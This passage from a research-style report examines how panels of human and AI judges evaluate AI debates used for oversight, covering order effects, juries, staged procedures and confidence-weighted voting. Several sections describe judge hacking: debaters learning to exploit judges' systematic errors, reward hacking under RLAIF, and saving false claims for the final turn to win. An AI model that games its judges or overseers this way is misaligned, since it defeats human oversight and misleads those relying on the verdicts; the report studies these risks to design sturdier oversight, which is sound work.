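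One explanation is that different models detect different flaws in a debate and can share them during discussion. Copies of one model make similar mistakes, so they have less to share. But the varied panels may just have contained better judges. When each model judged alone with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A panel whose members are easier to correct could improve during discussion even if variety had no effect.

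The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also can't show whether the gain came from the different models or from the demographic profiles, because every varied panel had both. An experimenter could find out by comparing each varied panel with panels made of copies of each of its members. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in varied panels, so their results don't show whether discussion is better than a simple vote there.

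### Order within the discussion

AI judges read each other's contributions as a transcript, so the order of that transcript could itself affect the results. To control for this, Carro and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the judges with true and false beliefs. They printed the first round of discussion from Judge 1 to Judge 7 and the second round in reverse. When they compared a true-belief majority with a false-belief one, they kept the same arrangement and changed only one judge's belief.

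In a seven-judge panel, the two rounds make up 14 contributions. Judge $i$ occupies places $i$ and $15-i$, so the average place is

$$\frac{i+(15-i)}{2}=7.5$$

for every judge. This removes any judge's advantage if influence rises or falls steadily through the text. It doesn't remove an advantage for the two ends. Judge 1 has both the first and the last contribution, while Judge 7 has places 7 and 8, in the middle. A reader who remembers beginnings and endings best would give Judge 1 the most weight in every discussion. Random assignment still prevents this from favouring one belief over many debates, but a single panel's verdict could depend on which judge happened to get the outer places.

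These controls limit order effects, but Carro and colleagues do not report repeating a discussion with the contributions in a different order. The experiment therefore does not show how much speaking order matters within a panel.

They did measure the effect of order in the debates themselves, using single AI judges. Three small open models strongly favoured the argument that appeared first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. The figures for Gemma-3-4B were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. The 2025 experiment with sequential turns found the opposite, an advantage for the second speaker, but it used a different format and different judges.

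### Panels that mix people and AI systems

In the mixed rooms, each person talked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. One AI judge held the true general belief and the other held the false one. They argued for different answers, each in three turns of up to 50 words. The people were right 54.3% of the time before the discussion and 57.1% after. Nine switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

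The AI judges' accuracy fell over the same period, from 98.8% to 88.4% for those with a true belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% for those with a false belief, which cancelled most of what they had gained from the debate. They stayed highly confident throughout. Judges with a false belief reported an average confidence above 84, though they were never right more than a third of the time.

These rooms are a poor test of whether people conform to machines, because the two AI judges took opposite sides and the person seldom faced a united majority. The discussion was more like a second short debate. Even after it, the AI judges agreed with each other in only 34% of rooms. In the other 66%, the person would have cast the deciding vote if the three had voted, so the panel would have been as reliable as that person.

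A more realistic mixed panel would use AI judges that form their own views. It would also have to deal with automation bias, since two AI judges that agree on a wrong answer could strongly pressure a human judge who is right.

### Judge hacking and the case for juries

The debaters in these experiments had not trained against their judges. Developers who use debate to train AI systems would repeatedly reward the winner, so the systems could learn what the judges get wrong. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discuss this problem, known as judge hacking, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

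Because the errors are systematic, a debater can learn to exploit them. If a judge is wrong at random one time in five, a debater can't cause the errors, and they average out over many debates. But if the judge is wrong whenever an argument contains a certain kind of statistic, a debater who uses that statistic will win more often, and training will reinforce its use. A judge who was right 80% of the time before training may then do much worse, because the debater now seeks out the cases the judge gets wrong.

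A jury can help if its members have different weaknesses. Suppose there are three kinds of judge, and each kind has a trick that fools it 80% of the time and the other two kinds 20% of the time. A debater who knows which kind of judge it faces can use the matching trick and win 80% of the time. Against three judges of that kind who vote independently and decide by majority, the same trick wins 90% of the time. Against a jury with one judge of each kind, any of the three tricks wins only 30% of the time.

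Some of this protection comes from uncertainty about who will judge, not from the jury. If the debater faced one judge of an unknown kind, each trick would work 40% of the time on average, and the mixed jury lowers this only to 30%. If a trick fools every kind of judge 80% of the time, it fools the majority of a three-judge jury 90% of the time.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues leave four questions open: how to use judges' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should deliberate, and whether it should include both people and AI systems. The experiments give only tentative answers. Using judges' confidence helped with human judges but was misleading with AI judges that held false beliefs, which were less confident when they were right. Among AI panels, discussion helped only the diverse ones, and adding AI judges to human panels had no clear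 benefit.

All these results concern average accuracy against debaters who were assigned fixed answers. Voudouris and colleagues argue that it is crucial to consider the worst case, where a debater can search for the claim that the jury judges least accurately. A jury could do well on Carro and colleagues' questions and still do badly against such a debater.

Some evidence suggests that training leads models to exploit judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes models trained on mathematics problems through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with rewards from an AI judge. Training a single model this way led to reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards without doing the task correctly. Training two models to debate each other reduced the problem. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, in which training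 with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to hack the judge. Both experiments used AI judges, and debaters might find different weaknesses in human judges.

### Speaking order as a target for training

Debaters could learn to exploit a predictable order effect. No known experiment has shown this, so it remains an inference from how training works. Liu and colleagues give some reason to take it seriously, because they found that changes in rhetoric moved human judges towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but each story had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the four stories could explain this. Liu and colleagues also told their debaters which rhetoric to use, and did not test whether debaters would discover it through training.

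The danger is clearest when debaters take turns in a known order. If judges give too much weight to what they read last, the second speaker can learn to save a false claim for the final turn. The first speaker can learn to rely on a vivid opening if judges settle on the first account they read.

With simultaneous turns, the designer can toss a coin for the position of the two texts after the debaters have written them. Let $w(s,1)$ and $w(s,2)$ be the chances that strategy $s$ wins when its text appears first and second. Training then rewards the average,

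$$\bar w(s)=\frac{w(s,1)+w(s,2)}{2}.$$

If going second raises every strategy's win rate by the same amount, it does not change which strategy is best for a debater to learn. It can change the best strategy when some strategies benefit more than others. For example, an honest argument might win 60% of the time in either position, while a striking false claim wins 40% of the time when it appears first and 84% when it appears second. The false claim averages 62%, so training slightly favours it even though each strategy appears first and second equally often. A debater that knew its position could average 72% by using the honest argument when first and the false claim when second.

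Adding judges does not remove this incentive. If three judges vote independently and the designer tosses a separate coin for each judge to set the order of arguments, the false claim wins 68% of the time and the honest argument 65%, so the false claim's advantage grows from two points to three. Separate coin tosses stop the order from misleading the whole panel at once, but a majority vote still magnifies any trick that works more than half the time on average. A developer would have to track how often honest and dishonest debaters win in each position during training to notice the problem.

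## Staged procedures that delay discussion

Forecasters, forensic scientists and managers also try not to give too much weight to the first evidence or opinion they hear. Some use staged procedures, in which people record their own judgment before they see information that could bias them or learn what others think. Researchers have tested several of these procedures on questions with known answers. The only known example of a staged procedure with AI debates is the panel experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which judges answered privately before and after they talked.

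### Estimating before talking

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a question privately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. They never meet, so a senior or forceful member has little chance to dominate. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed tests of the method in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, they did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

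A written summary can leave out much of the experts' reasoning. In estimate-talk-estimate, people still answer privately, but they talk before answering again. In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues found this more accurate than a Delphi-style exchange of written estimates, though one experiment is weak evidence that talking works better than written feedback.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines features of both. Each person studies the question and privately gives an estimate with an upper and lower bound. The group then sees everyone's estimates without names and discusses them with a facilitator. Each person then gives a final private estimate, and the organiser averages these. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, explains that scores stay anonymous and the discussion does not aim at consensus, to keep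 peer pressure from distorting individual judgments.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested IDEA on yes-or-no questions, which makes their experiment the closest to judging a debate. Twenty-five people in five groups assessed 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences, estimating the chance that another team repeating each study would find the same effect. For each finding, they had about 15 minutes alone and 15 minutes of discussion. Of the 625 estimates, 254 moved towards the right answer after discussion, 121 moved away from it, and 250 stayed the same. The improvements averaged 13 percentage points and the deteriorations 11, so the average estimate ended about three points closer to the truth, a small gain given that discussion doubled the time.

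In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran the whole process remotely. Participants forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish, and discussed their estimates by email for ten days. The 58 people who finished changed their best estimate on a median of only three of the 13 questions that the experimenters could score. About two thirds of these changes were improvements. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink, but participants seemed to anchor strongly on their first estimates. A private ballot in a debate could have the same drawback, because a judge who has written down a verdict may be slower to correct it.

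Neither experiment had a comparison group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the estimates.

### When other people's answers help

Showing people each other's answers can make a group less useful. In Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues' *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), 144 participants answered factual questions several times, and some saw other participants' estimates between attempts. Those who did gave more similar answers, but the group's collective error did not shrink. They also grew more confident, and the true value was more likely to lie near the edge of their range of answers or outside it. Lorenz and colleagues consider these effects misleading for anyone who relies on the group's advice.

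For example, suppose the true value is 60 and three people estimate 20, 50 and 80. After seeing each other's answers, they move to 45, 50 and 55. Their average is still 50, but the range no longer includes the truth, and an outsider may take the close agreement as a sign of reliability. Even so, the mean individual error has fallen from 23 to 10.

Studies can disagree about social influence because some measure individuals and others measure the group. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that the median individual error in one estimation task fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after participants interacted once, and to 9.8 after they interacted again. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social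 influence on a crowd also depends on how its initial estimates are distributed.

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The "debates" in the title are group discussions. Participants first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

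The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. But the agreed answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of five or ten initial answers. Discussion made groups less biased but pushed their answers further apart, so the benefit appeared only when the experimenters averaged several groups' answers.

A simple model shows how this works. Let $b$ be the bias that all groups share, $v$ the variance between groups and $m$ the number of groups. The expected squared error of their average is

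$$E=b^2+\frac{v}{m}.$$

Suppose discussion lowers the bias from 10 to 6 but raises the standard deviation between groups from 10 to 15:

| Groups averaged | Squared error without discussion | Squared error with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 261 |
| 2 | 150 | 149 |
| 4 | 125 | 92 |
| Very many | 100 | 36 |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the main pattern. Four groups that have talked do better than any number of groups that haven't, while a single group gains nothing. A designer with 20 judges might therefore do better by splitting them into four separate rooms than by holding one large discussion. This assumes that talking reduces the shared bias, which is less certain when every room has read the same misleading transcript.

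The experiment also includes the comparison missing from the IDEA studies. On questions the groups had not discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so answering again without discussion helped very little. When averaged, participants' final private answers were generally even more accurate than the groups' agreed answers, though this varied by question. This is a good reason to let people revise their answers privately after a discussion instead of making them agree.

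Carro and colleagues used part of this format for their panels, but discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. This may be because all the judges of a debate have read the same few hundred words, whereas people at a large event know different things about the Eiffel Tower.

### Facts that only one member noticed

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups pool their knowledge. In these tasks, the best choice becomes clear only when members combine what they know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate X has six strengths and three faults, and candidate Y has three strengths and six faults. All three judges know X's faults and Y's strengths. Each judge also knows two of X's strengths and two of Y's faults that the others don't.

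Each judge therefore sees two strengths and three faults in X, but three strengths and two faults in Y, and prefers Y. If the judges vote privately, Y wins unanimously. No weighting of the votes can correct this, because every judge favours the worse candidate. The judges can find the right answer only by sharing what they know.

Groups usually fail to do so. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues, who found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision than when every member had all the information. One reason is that more people can bring up a fact that everyone knows. If each of three judges has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, the chance that a fact known to all of them comes up is

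$$1-(1-0.3)^3\approx 66\%,$$

compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

Judges make the problem worse when they start by sharing their verdicts. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. If three judges begin by announcing that they favour Y, they may see little point in discussing X's strengths.

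Judges who read the same debate have no private facts in this strict sense, but they notice different things. For example, only one judge may see that a quotation in the second round contradicts a claim in the first. Unlike a group member with private information, she can point to the line, and the others can check it. Sharing should therefore be easier than in the laboratory tasks, provided she thinks the point is worth raising.

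### Holding back information and the overall verdict

Forensic scientists face a similar problem, because an analyst who has seen a suspect's DNA profile may read an unclear crime-scene sample as a match. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, in which the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. In a later version by Itiel Dror and colleagues, analysts also record their confidence and may make only limited changes afterwards.

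The evidence that knowing about a case can bias analysts is stronger than the evidence that staged procedures help. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian gave DNA data from a real case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about it. The original analysts had concluded they could not exclude the suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. Knowledge of the case may have swayed the original analysts, but this was a single case, and the 17 could have disagreed for other reasons.

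Designers of a debate can likewise conceal anything judges don't need in order to weigh the arguments, such as which model wrote which text, what the AI answers when asked directly, and how other judges have voted. The order of the arguments is harder to deal with, since a judge has to read one side first.

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, 2019) recommends that managers choose a few separate questions in advance, score each on its own evidence, and form an overall view only when all the scores are in. A company considering a takeover might score the target's finances, technology and staff before anyone says whether to buy it. This is meant to keep an early overall impression from influencing the later scores.

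Staged procedures have been compared to structured job interviews, in which interviewers predict performance better by asking every candidate the same questions and scoring the answers separately. In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation with later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. However, the two kinds of interview differ in several ways, so we can't tell from these estimates how much of the improvement comes from delaying the verdict.

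Before choosing a winner, a debate judge could similarly rate whether each side answered the strongest objection and whether its quotations support its claims. But splitting up a case can make judgments worse, since mock jurors reached verdicts that fitted the evidence better when they heard the evidence as a story. Letting judges read the whole debate normally and give these ratings at the end would probably be safer.

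### Putting the stages together

The protocol below combines these ideas for a panel judging an AI debate, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The times are rough estimates for a debate of about 600 words, the length Carro and colleagues used.

| Stage | Failure it guards against | Strength of the evidence | Time per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Debaters write their openings simultaneously, and a coin toss for each judge decides which she reads first | An advantage for the second speaker, and an order effect that misleads the whole panel | Moderate: clear order effects with separate clues and some AI judges, but little direct evidence from people judging debates | No extra time |
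| 2. Judges read the full exchange before anyone talks | Group lock-in, or too much weight on whatever follows an early discussion | Moderate: Kerr and Jung found the second problem in mock juries, but field studies found no clear effect | 3 minutes |
| 3. Each judge casts a private ballot with a confidence and reasons | Conformity, and the loss of a minority's evidence | Good for keeping opinions independent, weaker for the effect on final accuracy | 2 minutes |
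| 4. The panel discusses reasons before seeing the verdicts | Overlooked facts, and deference to the majority | Mixed: good results with Navajas and colleagues, small gains with IDEA, none in the one AI debate experiment | 10 minutes |
| 5. Each judge privately revises her ballot | Sticking to a view for the sake of appearances, or giving way in public | Moderate, but mostly from numerical estimates | 1 minute |
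| 6. The designer counts the votes without requiring agreement | Agreement on a wrong answer | Moderate for AI panels, little direct evidence for human ones | No extra time |

The coin toss can cover the whole transcript if the later rounds are simultaneous too, but otherwise only the openings.

Stage 4 departs from IDEA, where group members see each other's estimates before they talk. The hidden-profile experiments support hiding the verdicts, but this is difficult because a judge who writes "A never answered the objection" has more or less revealed her vote. To disguise the votes, the ballot could ask all judges for the best point on each side and the question they think decides the debate. A coordinator would then list the points without names and have the panel check them against the transcript.

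Some indirect evidence supports concentrating on the deciding question. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems work together to find the crux of their disagreement and allowed them to change sides. Weaker AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debates. But the new format changed how the systems presented arguments, not how a panel discussed them. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that both systems were generally trying to reason honestly, which debate designers can't take for granted.

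Discussion takes by far the most time of any stage. Each judge spends about 5 minutes on reading and the first ballot, then another 11 on discussion and revision, so a panel of five uses about 80 minutes of judges' time, plus the coordinator's. The designer could instead collect private ballots from fifteen judges using 75 minutes of their time. If judges are right 60% of the time and err independently, increasing the panel from five to fifteen raises the accuracy of a majority vote from 68% to 79%, and discussion among five judges would have to be remarkably good to match that.

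Discussion is a better use of time than collecting more private votes, however, when judges are likely to make the same mistake and someone on the panel is likely to catch it. More votes can't correct a misreading that most judges share. In the earlier example, where half of each judge's opinions came from a common impression of the transcript, a panel of fifteen was slightly less accurate than a panel of five. In a discussion, a judge who has noticed the misreading can explain it to the others.

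### Five judges, two possible verdicts

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe privately choose A with confidence 55, 60 and 55, while Dan and Eve choose B with confidence 90 and 85. A wins a simple majority vote three to two. If each vote is weighted by confidence, B wins 175 to 170.

The majority is the better guide if judges' confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time, however confident she is, and the judges err independently. Two of the three votes for A then cancel the two votes for B, and the remaining vote gives A a 60% chance of being correct.

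The weighted vote is better if confident judges are right more often. Let $a$ be the accuracy of judges who are as unsure as Ana, Ben and Chloe, and $b$ the accuracy of judges who are as sure as Dan and Eve. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the judges err independently, B is more likely to be correct when

$$\left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^2>\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^3.$$

If the unsure judges are right 56% of the time, Dan and Eve need to be right only about 59% of the time for B to be the better choice.

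Figures published by Carro and colleagues suggest the real gap is wider. Single judges and members of the human discussion groups who reported a confidence of at least 85 after the debate were right 75% of the time. They made up 27.6% of the sample, and overall accuracy was 61.3%, so the rest were right about 56% of the time. At these rates, B has about an 81% chance of being correct.

A score of 175 to 170 makes this look much closer than it is. If the judges' confidence is their estimated chance of being right, someone at 55 is close to guessing, yet her vote still counts for more than half as much as Dan's. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, use a weight based on the odds instead:

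$$w=\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the judge's confidence as a probability. A guess at 50% then counts for nothing. With natural logarithms, the three votes for A add up to 0.81 and the two for B to 3.93, which would make B 96% likely to be right. That is probably too high, because it takes Dan's and Eve's confidence at face value, and judges that sure of themselves were right only 75% of the time in the debate experiment.

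Meyen and colleagues tested this rule with 21 students in groups of three. Each student saw a different rapid sequence of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. The log-odds rule gave the best available answer in 76.2% of trials, compared with 66.7% for a simple majority. Groups that talked also reached 76.2%, so they used their members' confidence about as well as the formula did. But the difference of nearly ten points between the two voting rules amounts to only eight of 84 trials, and the experimenters designed half of the trials to make the two rules disagree.

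The students' evidence was independent because each saw a separate sequence. Meyen and colleagues contrast this with radiologists who all study the same X-ray and can all be misled by its quality. Debate judges, like the radiologists, all work from the same material. If Dan and Eve both relied on the same paragraph, their two votes might carry no more information than one. In that case, given the accuracy rates above, the chance that B is right would fall from 81% to about 59%. The three judges who chose A may also share an error, which would raise that chance again.

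Confidence can also vary between people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, Eve might say 85 about everything. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that pairs of people with similar ability gained from deciding together, while pairs with unequal ability lost. A designer can check whether each judge's confidence matches her accuracy by having her practise on debates with known answers. AISI lists as an open question whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated people would improve the training of AI systems.

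The practice debates need to include debaters that have trained against human judges, because such debaters might learn a trick that makes people confident in wrong answers. If judges who report confidence of 85 or more are right less than half the time when a debater uses the trick, Dan's and Eve's confidence becomes evidence against B. The trick is less effective under a simple majority vote, because the debater has to fool three judges, however confident the first two are.

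The discussion may show which of these situations the panel is in. Suppose the list of reasons includes a quotation from the second round that contradicts A's main claim, and only Dan and Eve had noticed it. Everyone checks the transcript, and Ana and Chloe switch to B on their revised ballots, with confidence 70 and 65. B now wins under both rules.

Or imagine that Dan and Eve were impressed by a figure in B's final text. Ben points out that it appears nowhere earlier and that A had no turn left to answer it. Dan and Eve still choose B, but with confidence 60 and 55. A now wins under both rules, by three votes to two and by 170 to 115. The two discussions start from identical ballots, so any formula applied to those ballots would give the same result in both cases.

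To save time, a designer could hold a discussion only when the majority and weighted votes disagree. This would concentrate effort on close cases, but it would miss panels that agree on a wrong answer because most members overlooked the same fact. Also discussing a random sample of the unanimous cases would show how often that happens. It is best to decide before the session whether the first or the revised ballots count, and which rule will be used to count them, so that no one can later choose the rule that produces the answer they prefer.

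### Rating along the way or only at the end

Judges give no verdict until they have read everything, so the protocol doesn't record when they made up their minds. If Dan moved to B only after the final text, that might mean the last word had too much influence. Collecting a rating after every round would reveal such a shift, but it could also change the result. Interim ratings increased recency in Wojciechowski and colleagues' criminal cases, whereas making a choice halfway through reduced the weight of later evidence in Talluri and colleagues' tasks. The effect may therefore depend on whether judges give a graded rating or have to pick a side.

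One way to avoid the problem is to ask each judge only once but stop different judges at different points. Some rate the debate after the first round, others after the second, and the rest after the third. The groups' averages show how opinion changes, and no judge's rating can affect a later one. This takes many more people, because opinions vary between judges.

Suppose judges rate how likely A is to be right on a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the experimenter wants to measure the average shift between two rounds to within 5 points either way. If different judges rate in each round, she needs about 277 per round, or 554 in total. If the same judges rate in both rounds and their two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, she needs about 83, but the second ratings then come from people who have already committed to a rating.

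As a compromise, designers can keep the voting panel free of interim ratings and have a separate group of observers rate the same debates after every round. The observers' ratings show drift without influencing the verdict. Assigning people to the two groups at random also lets designers compare the groups' final ballots. If the groups differ in accuracy or in how strongly they favour the last text, giving interim ratings is changing judgments. If they don't differ in a large enough sample, designers could ask voting judges for interim ratings too, at least on similar debates.

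The designer also has to decide whether to show the debaters these ratings. Like a panel's early discussion, the ratings could help an honest debater correct a misunderstanding or help a dishonest one exploit it.
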